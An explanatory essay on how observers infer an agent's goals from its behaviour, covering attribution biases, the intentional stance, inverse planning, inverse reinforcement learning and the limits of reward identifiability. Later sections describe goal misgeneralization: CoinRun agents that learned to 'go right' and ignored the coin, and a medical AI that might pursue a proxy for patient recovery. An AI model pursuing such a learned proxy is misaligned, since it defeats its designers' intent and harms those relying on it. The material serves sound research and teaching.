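Psychologists have studied the mistakes untrained observers make. Jones and Harris (1967) asked American students to read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro, supposedly written by another student for an exam. Some readers learned that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others that the instructor had assigned it. All the readers estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

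| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If an instructor assigns sides without regard to students' opinions, the side an essay takes is no evidence of what its writer thinks. The readers took the assignment into account, but only enough to halve the difference. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias, the tendency to infer that people are inclined towards whatever they do, even when their situation explains it.

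It isn't entirely clear how much of that difference is a mistake. A fluent and enthusiastic essay may be some evidence of sympathy, even from someone who was told to write it, and later experiments did find smaller effects when the essay was weak. Suspicion also reduces the effect. When Fein, Hilton and Miller (1990) gave readers a reason to think that the writer was trying to please a professor, the readers became much more cautious about what the writer really believed.

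The basic result has replicated many times, but when Bauman and Skitka (2010) ran a version with a representative sample of American adults, only about half showed the bias. The evidence is weaker for a related and equally famous claim, that people explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character. Textbooks long taught this asymmetry, but Malle (2006) combined 173 studies of it and found an average effect close to zero.

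Moral disapproval also distorts judgements of intention. Knobe (2003) told 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. An adviser tells him that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much money as he can. He approves the programme, and the environment suffers. For half of the participants, the programme helped the environment instead of harming it, and the story was otherwise the same.

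When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said that the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally. Yet the environmental effect is a side effect in both stories by either version of the counterfactual test, because the chairman cares only about profit and would have acted the same way without that effect. Participants may have made the "backwards inference" described earlier, from a bad outcome to a bad mind, even though they knew exactly what the chairman was thinking.

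Many Labs 2 (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated 28 well-known psychology experiments in many countries, tested this result on nearly 8,000 people and found an effect at least as large as the original. Its meaning is less certain. Guglielmo and Malle (2010) let people choose the best description of what the chairman did. Most chose that he had *knowingly* harmed the environment, and hardly anyone chose "intentionally". So the 82% may partly reflect a question that gave people no other way to say that he knew and should have cared. It doesn't establish that most people can't tell an aim from a side effect, but it is a reason not to assume that a witness who says "intentionally" is describing an aim.

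Rosset (2008) made the broadest claim, that people assume by default that any action is intentional and have to make an effort to see it as an accident. In one study, participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and decided whether the person had done it on purpose. Those who had 2.4 seconds to answer chose "on purpose" significantly more often than those who had 5 seconds. Guessing could contribute to this difference, because hurried people guess more, which pushes their answers towards an even split. But it can't explain another of her studies, in which participants described the actions in their own words and often interpreted them as intentional, even when they were things people usually do by accident, such as breaking a vase.

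This finding is the least secure of the three. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012) looked for the same default and reported evidence against it in *Intentional Inferences Are Not More Likely than Unintentional Ones*. How an event is described may matter a good deal. "She broke the vase" makes the woman the subject of an active verb, and a reader might picture something different if told that the vase fell when she walked past.

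## Working backwards from behaviour to goals

Despite these mistakes, people predict one another well, mostly by assuming that others want sensible things and know how to get them. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) imagines someone overhearing Mrs Gardner on the phone. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and Mrs Gardner asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The eavesdropper can predict that a car will soon pull up outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. Predicting this from physics alone would require calculating the path of every vehicle the car might hit on the way.

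### The intentional stance

Dennett calls the eavesdropper's method the intentional stance. It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what furthers those wants in the light of those beliefs.

By default, an observer assumes that an agent believes the relevant truths it has had a chance to learn and wants obvious things such as food, comfort and survival. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation.

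Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting. The physical stance relies on what things are made of, as when a cook knows what happens to a pot left on the burner. The design stance relies on what a thing is for, as when someone glances at an alarm clock and knows when it will ring, without needing to know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Neither is much use to a person playing chess against a computer. But if they assume that the computer wants to win, they can ignore most of its legal moves, because usually only about half a dozen are worth considering. The intentional stance often can't predict the exact move, just as it can predict which side a politician will take but not the words of the speech.

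One objection to the method is that it works on everything. Dennett's own example is the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we should predict that it won't move, and it doesn't. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern wouldn't move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. But with people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance lets us make predictions that we couldn't practically make any other way.

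That answer seems to make goals depend on how clever the observer is, since a good enough physicist wouldn't need the intentional stance for people either. Dennett had encouraged this reading in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. By 1981 he was arguing that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 shares. If they don't realise that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern.

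Dennett goes further and claims that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. He admits that he has persuaded few people. An observer doesn't have to settle that question to infer what an agent was trying to achieve.

### Finding a goal without finding a mind

Some ants build traps from plant hair and fungus, then sting the large insects they catch. The traps are plainly for catching insects, and we can say so without claiming that any ant intends to catch one. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill uses this example in his lecture *The Teleological Stance* to distinguish goals from mental states. A goal is an outcome an action is directed at, such as the capture of an insect. An intention is a representation of that outcome in the agent's mind, and it is only one of the things that could direct an action at it.

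Butterfill uses the term "pure goal ascription" for inferring a goal from movements and their effects without assuming anything about the agent's mental states. He reconstructs a proposal by the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely roughly as follows:

1. The action is directed at some goal.
2. Actions of this type normally bring about outcomes like *G*.
3. No available alternative would have been a significantly better means to *G*.
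4. *G* is desirable.
5. No other outcome that is at least comparably desirable fits the action as well.
6. So *G* is a goal of the action.

Premises 4 and 5 are needed because the first three would count too many of an action's effects as goals. Someone who pours tea into a mug also moves their elbow and pushes some air around, and pouring tea is a good means to both, but only the tea is desirable. "Desirable" has to mean something like objectively good for the agent, because if it means that the agent desires it, the argument assumes the mental state it was supposed to do without. This definition works for ants and food, but less well for a man who collects bottle tops, which are not obviously good for him.

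Babies seem to make a similar inference. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes experiments by Gergely, Csibra and others which found that infants between six and twelve months old expect even a moving shape on a screen to take an efficient route to its goal, and to change its route when the obstacles change.

The argument's main weakness is that its conclusions are all-or-nothing. If a woman is walking towards both a bakery and a post office, premise 5 fails for both and we learn nothing, even if hardly anyone uses the post office. We would do better to say how probable each goal is.

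### Inverse planning, step by step

Planning starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with what an agent did and works out which goals would have made it a sensible plan. It requires a list of possible goals, a prior probability for each, and a model of how likely an agent with each goal would be to act in each way. Bayes' rule then combines them:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, setting}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, setting}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{setting})$$

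The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The calculation is the same as in the example of the deleted file.

The model of behaviour has to allow for mistakes, since real agents don't always take the best action. Baker and colleagues use the softmax rule, as is commonly done. It makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{b \times \text{value}}$, where $b$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At $b = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and when $b$ is large it almost always chooses the best action.

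For example, suppose an agent can step left or right. If its goal is X, a step left is better by 2 units, and if its goal is Y, a step right is better by 2. The softmax rule then gives

$$P(\text{left} \mid X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2b}}$$

and the probability of a step left under Y is 1 minus this. With $b = 1$, the agent steps left 88% of the time under X and 12% of the time under Y, so one step left has a likelihood ratio of about 7.4 in favour of X. With $b = 0.1$, the figures are 55% and 45%, and the ratio is only 1.2. Starting from even odds, the probability that the goal is X is:

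| Steps left, with none to the right | Reliable agent ($b = 1$) | Unreliable agent ($b = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 55% |
| 2 | 98% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 88% |

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how competent we assume the agent to be. We learn as much from one step by the reliable agent as from ten by the unreliable one. Similarly, when a commuter turns left out of a station, we can guess a good deal about where she is going, but we learn almost nothing when a lost tourist does the same.

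We usually don't know $b$, but behaviour can also be evidence about its value. Suppose the agent takes six steps left and four right. Opposite steps cancel out, leaving two to the left, so the probability of X is again 98% for the reliable agent and 60% for the unreliable one. But a reliable agent takes the worse step only 12% of the time, so four out of ten would be surprising. If the goal is X, this sequence is about twelve times as probable from the unreliable agent. Assuming $b = 1$ without checking would therefore lead to far too much confidence in X.

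### Do people reason like this?

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning as a theory of how people infer goals. In their first experiment, 16 people from MIT's pool of volunteers watched animations of a dot moving around a simple maze with three marked locations, A, B and C. The researchers told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the three locations. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants picked the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were in comparison.

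The most revealing mazes had a gap in the wall between the alien and its two possible goals, A in the upper right corner and B in the lower right. When the wall was solid, going around the top was the efficient route to either goal, and people rated A and B about equally likely. When there was a gap, an alien heading for B should have cut through it. If it went around the top anyway, people treated the route it hadn't taken as evidence and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest moves fitted both goals equally well.

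The researchers compared people's answers with the predictions of four models. The models differ in how they explain, for example, a woman who walks down the street, then stops, turns and runs back the way she came. The first, in which agents have one fixed goal, can explain this only as erratic behaviour. The second allows goals to change, so she may have changed her mind. The third allows subgoals, so she may have posted a letter before going on to her real destination. The fourth is a simple rule of thumb that uses only her latest move and treats whatever it took her towards as her goal.

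In the second experiment, another 16 people saw almost the same paths, but judged afterwards which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys by one alien, then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

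| Model | Goal during the journey | Goal in hindsight | Predicting the next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goals can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals allowed | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The third experiment separates the models best. Some aliens repeatedly went out of their way to pass through the same square. The fixed-goal model always predicted a direct route next time. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a passing change of goal, so it couldn't learn that another was likely. People expected the alien to repeat the detour, and they were more confident when it was longer or when they had seen it from several starting points. We reason in the same way about a colleague who drives past the same supermarket on her way home from both the office and the dentist.

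The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because even the rule of thumb scored 0.96, almost as much as the best model. It did well because on most paths the latest move points to the same goal as the whole journey. Its large errors all came from the mazes with a gap. The fixed-goal model fitted best with $b$ set to 0.5, compared with 2 for the changing-goal model, because it allowed too few goals to explain detours without assuming a clumsier agent.

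No single model matched people's judgments best in all three experiments. The participants also had an easier task than most observers, because they knew that the dots had goals, and in the first two experiments the possible goals were marked on the screen. The correlations measure how well the models agree with people, not whether people are right, and the studies in the previous section show that people can misjudge intentions.

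### The same idea in machine learning

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation a system might end up in, and the system learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) address the opposite problem of finding the reward function from observed behaviour. The two main uses they had in mind were discovering what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising, and teaching a machine a skill by example, which helps when a skill is easier to demonstrate than to define. For example, most people can drive through a busy town, but few could write down how many seconds of delay are worth a slightly smaller risk of hitting a cyclist.

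They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which in the left-right example means an infinitely large $b$. A single step left would then prove that the goal was X, and a later step right would rule out both goals. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine an expert's actions with prior knowledge to get a probability for each reward function instead of a single answer. This is essentially inverse planning with rewards in place of goals.

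Copying an expert may not require the right answer, however. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm would perform nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standards, even though it might never recover the expert's reward function. That is good news for anyone who wants a machine to drive. It is bad news for anyone who wants to know what the driver cares about, because a successful imitation doesn't show that the imitator has found the right goal. (There are also proofs that behaviour alone can't settle the question, which the next section covers.)

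### Is there a goal at all?

So far we have assumed that the agent has a goal. Inverse planning will return the most probable goal on its list even when applied to a leaf blowing across a car park. As with the unlisted suspect in the deleted-file example, the solution is to add the missing hypothesis, here that the thing has no goal.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this by comparing two kinds of description. A device is something we describe by how it reacts to its inputs, and an agent is something we describe by what it is trying to achieve. Any system can be described either way, but one description is often much simpler. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. The neural network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is simpler to describe as an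 agent. Describing how it reacts would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way.

They tested the idea on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. One hypothesis was that the triangle was a device whose moves each depended on its last move and what was in front of it. The other was that it was an agent heading for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. Both hypotheses started with a probability of one half. Each was scored by averaging over its many specific versions, so a hypothesis flexible enough to fit almost any path got less credit for fitting the path the triangle took.

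| What the triangle did | Better described as | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | Agent | Over a trillion to 1 |
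| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path in the fourth row was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one. The balloon it led to was hard to reach, so even a clumsy route there was difficult to explain as a series of reactions. The fifth result depends on letting the agent change its goal. When Orseau and colleagues used an agent model with one fixed goal, the device model explained the path better.

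The other rows show how much the result depends on the list of hypotheses. A triangle that moves at random is neither reacting to its surroundings nor heading for a balloon, but the calculation allowed only those two explanations, so it favoured "device" for lack of a better option. The triangle that turned at walls might have been trying to avoid them, but wall-avoidance wasn't one of the four goals. Orseau and colleagues think the simple rule for turning makes such a goal unnecessary. They may well be right, but the odds in the table don't test that.

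MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how strongly a system's behaviour points to a given goal. They imagine a mouse in a corridor, with cheese on the left or the right at random. They then find the softmax rule that best predicts the mouse's choices on the assumption that it is pursuing the cheese (or avoiding it), and measure how much better this does than a random guess. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability $p$, wherever the cheese is, the score works out as

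$$\ln 2 + p \ln p + (1 - p)\ln(1 - p)$$

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, one that finds it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that wanders at random scores 0. The best-fitting value of $b$ for the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time is about 0.69. A mouse as reliable as the first agent in the left-right example would score 0.33, and one as unreliable as the second agent would score 0.005.

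The cheese has to be moved around. A mouse that always turns left then finds it half the time and scores 0, as it should. If the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would get the full score of 0.69. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the mouse finds the cheese or avoids it.

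MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on simulated agents crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. When they made the target larger, even agents that behaved perfectly scored lower on pursuing it. A result that most ways of behaving would achieve is weak evidence of the agent's goal, as with the owners who profit from warehouse fires.

An observer who arrives after the act can't calculate the measure from only a record of what happened, because it requires trying out different ways of behaving in the same environment. The score also depends on which outcomes the observer thinks to measure. Any perfectly predictable system, such as Dennett's lectern, gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, while an agent that is strongly pursuing something nobody measured may get a low score.

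Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In one of their examples, the maze contains no cheese, so every path is equally good for getting cheese and a random walk looks the same as a determined search. I don't think this example strongly supports their conclusion, because every path scores 0, and MacDermott and colleagues already say that a low score may mean only a lack of evidence. Putting cheese in the maze would fix the problem.

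An agent may also score consistently low because it can't do the task, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. The paper therefore first tests what the agent can do, then varies the maze without changing its difficulty.

The harder problem Rajcic and Søgaard raise is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a wide margin. Experiments can distinguish between some of these goals. We could replace the cheese with bread, or watch whether the player keeps chasing every ball when she is already far ahead. But each experiment can distinguish only between descriptions someone has thought of, and there is always a more detailed description that fits everything seen so far.

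## Why the same behaviour fits many goals

A woman walks past a café without going in. She may not want coffee. She may want some but not know the café is there, because it has only a small sign. Or she may have meant to stop but forgotten because she was thinking about work. The first explanation concerns her goal, the second her beliefs, and the third how competently she acts on both. All three make it likely that she walks past, so seeing her do it gives little reason to prefer one over the others.

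This is a case of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well. The problem is worse than not knowing whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese or any cheese, because we don't know whether she wants coffee at all.

If a woman walks past a café, a friend could point it out to her. If she then goes in, she probably hadn't known about it. If she still walks past, she may not want coffee, or she may want it but be short of money or trying to give up coffee. We can infer her goal from this test only if we assume that someone who wants coffee and knows where to get it will go in.

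In the softmax rule from the previous section, a stronger preference can exactly offset lower reliability. An agent for whom left was better by 2 units stepped left 88% of the time when its reliability, $b$, was 1. It would do the same if left were better by 20 units and $b$ were 0.1, because the probability depends only on the product of these two numbers. So we can't tell from its steps whether an agent cares a little and acts reliably or cares ten times as much and acts clumsily.

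### A reward that explains everything

Even if we assume that an agent has no false beliefs and always takes the best action for its goal, many goals still fit its behaviour. For example, if an agent gets the same reward whatever it does, every action is optimal, so that goal fits any behaviour.

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal. Let $V$ be the total future reward that the agent can expect from each situation if it keeps behaving as observed, with later rewards counting for less. The behaviour is optimal if, for every alternative action $a$,

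$$P_\pi V \ge P_a V$$

where $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the observed behaviour and under the alternative. If the reward is the same everywhere, $V$ is the same everywhere too, the two sides are equal, and the condition holds for any behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions "silly", but no observation can exclude them.

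Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate harmless ambiguities from serious ones. The choice of scale is harmless, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The serious ambiguity is between goals that lead to the same behaviour in the setting we observed but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

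More experiments can remove the serious kind of ambiguity. Suppose a mouse prefers cheese to bread and bread to nothing, and we set the value of cheese at 1 and of nothing at 0. To find bread's value, we offer the mouse a choice between bread and a door that has cheese behind it half the time. If it takes the door, bread is worth no more than 0.5, and next time we put cheese behind the door only a quarter of the time. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices locate the value to within about a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove more generally that an observer who can freely choose the agent's environments needs only a small number of them to recover any reward function that isn't constant, apart from its units and zero point.

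Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a similar result for agents whose choices are partly random in a mathematically specified way. Observing such an agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about future rewards, can be enough to identify its goal.

Both results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. In our experiment, the observer would misjudge the goal of a mouse that loves bread but can't resist opening doors.

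### The rational agent and its mirror image

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, representing its goal, and a planner $p$, which turns any goal into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

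Any goal at all can be part of a pair that fits. We just need a planner that ignores the goal and always produces $\pi$. Most people would call that cheating, because the planner has the behaviour built into it. The mirror image of a sensible pair is harder to dismiss:

1. Suppose that $p$ and $R$ together produce the observed behaviour, so $p(R) = \pi$.
2. Define the mirror-image planner, $-p$, as one that does for any goal what $p$ would do for the opposite goal.
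3. Give the mirror-image planner the goal $-R$, the opposite of $R$. It does what $p$ would do for the opposite of $-R$, which is $R$.
4. So $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, and the mirror-image pair fits too.

If $p$ is fully rational, $-p$ always does the worst possible thing for its goal. A chess grandmaster who wins every game may want to win and be brilliant at it, or she may want to lose and be as bad at losing as anyone could be. Watching more games won't show which is true, because both explanations predict the same move in every position. In the softmax example, the mirror image of an agent that wants X and has $b = 1$ is one that wants Y and has $b = -1$.

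| The grandmaster's goal | How she turns goals into moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Always plays the best move for her goal |
| To lose | Always plays the worst move for her goal |
| None | Plays these moves whatever her goal is |
| To play exactly these moves | Always does what satisfies her goal immediately |

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't select the first row. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for any pair that fits the behaviour becomes a program for the behaviour if we add an instruction to run the planner on the goal, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But a few extra lines also turn a program for the behaviour into a program for the pair in the third or fourth row, so those pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. The pair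 in the second row needs only a couple more minus signs than the first.

The proof requires a programming language in which these operations are short. (In a language designed for the purpose, the right answer could be the single character 0.) The proof also allows small differences in length, and these might matter. If we halve the prior probability for each extra bit of program, and the minus signs add five bits, then the hypothesis that the grandmaster wants to lose starts at odds of 1 to 32. But a language that expressed "worst" more briefly than "best" would favour that hypothesis instead, and the choice of language is not evidence of what grandmasters want.

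Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation we'd consider right is usually much more complex than the silly ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's goals would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake, while the pair with no goal only has to reproduce the prices. Their conjecture seems plausible to that extent, since we can't tell from the prices alone which part was a mistake.

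### How much of the goal can we recover?

People routinely infer one another's goals and often agree about them, even though the proof applies to human observers too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

Some of these assumptions rule out many possible goals. If we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random, we can rule out the grandmaster who wants to lose. If we also assume that goals are about things like money and winning, not about making one particular series of movements, we can rule out the fourth row of the table.

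Assumptions are much less helpful for separating goals from systematic mistakes. Suppose a woman would rather not smoke, but has a craving every evening and smokes on nine days out of ten. An observer who uses the softmax rule, with $b = 1$ and a difference of 2 units, gives someone with her preference only a 12% chance of smoking on any day. The observer will favour the hypothesis that she prefers to smoke by nearly nine million to one. Watching her for another ten days would only make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the rule treats her lapses as independent slips.

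A better model would include cravings, but then someone has to decide which choices come from cravings and which from preferences, and people disagree about this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and another study in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational. Some participants in that study changed their minds after hearing an argument.

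Observing the agent in many situations doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, and the result still holds. What additional observations can achieve depends on what we assume:

| Assumption about the agent | After one situation | After every situation |
|---|---|---|
| It always does the best thing for its goal | Many goals fit | We know the goal, apart from its units, unless the agent is indifferent to everything |
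| It does better than chance, but may have biases | Many goals fit | The opposite goal is excluded, but we can't fully separate goals from biases |
| None | Any goal fits | Any goal still fits |

A further option is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only a pair of tens could beat. Bob has been betting as if he had that pair. Alice could fold and let him take the money, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

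Alice may want the money. She has worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have two tens, so she expects to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a big pot. She has judged from his confidence that he has the tens, so she expects to lose. These goals are opposites, but combined with different beliefs they lead to the same action.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates its chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when that chance is high or low. We would still have to know that a variable called "chance of winning" represents that, and the variables in a human brain have no labels. With a human Alice, it would be easier to let her see Bob's cards. If she had the better hand and folded anyway, we could be fairly sure she wasn't playing for money.

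### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Observers often care less about what an agent wants than about what it will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far past behaviour can answer that question. They start from generous assumptions:

1. The agent acts as if it had a model of what causes what in the world.
2. It chooses whatever does best according to that model.
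3. The observer knows how the agent scores outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. In the setting where the observer has watched it, the agent's model correctly predicts what each decision leads to.

They then put limits on the "preference gap", which is how much better the agent expects one decision to be than another in a new setting. If the agent would expect the same decision to be better under every world model that fits the evidence, the observer can rule out the other decision.

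In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell from the outside which type a patient is.

| Type | Blood pressure | With treatment A | With treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Ill | Well |
| 2 | Poor | Ill | Well |
| 3 | Poor | Well | Ill |
| 4 | Good | Well | Well |
| 5 | Poor | Ill | Ill |

Now a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The AI has learned how types 1 and 4 respond when their blood pressure is good, but it has never seen the other three types with good blood pressure, so its model could predict anything for them. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit all the existing data perfectly. In one, treatment A would cure 20% of the new patients and B would cure 80%. In the other, A would cure 80% and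 B would cure 40%. We can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, because we don't know which model it has.

In this example, the gap in favour of B must lie within the range

$$P_B(\text{good, well}) - P_A(\text{good, well}) \pm \big(1 - P(\text{good})\big)$$

where $P_B(\text{good, well})$ is the share of all patients who had good blood pressure and recovered with B, and similarly for A. That gives 0.4 − 0.2 ± 0.6, or anything from −0.4 to 0.8. The first two numbers come from patients the AI has seen in the relevant condition, and the last is the share it hasn't.

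Suppose instead that 90% of the original patients had good blood pressure, and that 60% of all patients had good blood pressure and recovered with B, compared with 20% for A. The range would be 0.4 ± 0.1. B would be better under every model that fits the data, so we could confidently predict that the AI would choose it. Past behaviour is a good guide when the new setting is mostly made up of situations the agent has already encountered.

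The limits are wider under weaker assumptions. Bellot and colleagues calculate that if the AI's model may be slightly wrong about the original patients, the range in the first example grows to between −0.55 and 0.88. The AI might also be pursuing something that usually goes along with recovery, instead of recovery itself. If the two agree in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the two are related, behaviour places no limit on the gap. The same is true if the AI learns that something affecting blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what.

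### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known early experiment on what happens when observers are wrong about which goal an agent has learned. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agent got a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level.

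During training, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour. The likelihood ratio between them is 1 on every level, so it is still 1 after 100,000 levels. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

That result is strong evidence that the coin wasn't the goal, but it doesn't establish that the goal was to go right. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, so "go right" explained its movements better than "go to the wall". Yet the part of the system that estimated future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, so an observer who had looked only at that part would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

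The number of coins an agent collects can also be misleading, because the coin is often on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the first agent's small advantage may just reflect skill at avoiding lava and monsters. Turning back for a coin is much better evidence of wanting it than picking it up in passing. A second agent, which had continued learning on the new levels without any information about rewards, went back for coins in situations where the standard agent stayed stuck.

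Fairly small changes to the training separated the two goals. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent became much better at pursuing the coin when they placed it randomly in 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

Sometimes it isn't clear which goal the designers should have expected. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In training, "find the line" and "find the yellow thing" had always led to the same behaviour, so a designer who wanted the agent to seek lines had given it no reason to prefer them.

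### Is there a fact about what an agent is after?

Rajcic and Søgaard think that such problems go deeper than a shortage of experiments. Besides the example of the maze without cheese, they have a more general argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. We are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict it.
2. Different descriptions of the system and its possible goals can predict it equally well.
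3. So a measure of goal-directedness tells us how well the system fits the description we chose.
4. So it doesn't measure an objective property of the system.

The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth doesn't follow. Whether a key fits a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, once we've chosen a list of goals and a model of how agents make mistakes, whether one goal predicts the behaviour better than another is a matter of fact. We still choose the list, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score can hide that choice.

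They also point out that agents respond to one another. Suppose two mice are racing for the same cheese, and one turns away. It may have lost the scent, or it may be trying to mislead the other mouse. To tell which, we have to consider what each mouse expects the other to expect, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. This is a serious practical obstacle, but the mouse can still have a goal even if nobody can work out what it is.

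Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard also tested this, by training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They attribute this to networks being able to achieve the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no recognisable mark on the weights. They admit that a different classifier might have succeeded, so the result is weak evidence that no such mark exists.

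The more recent study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success by examining a network while it worked. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and trained a second network to reconstruct from them what the model represented at each position on the grid. The resulting maps were about 70% accurate. They showed walls only vaguely, but on average placed both the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

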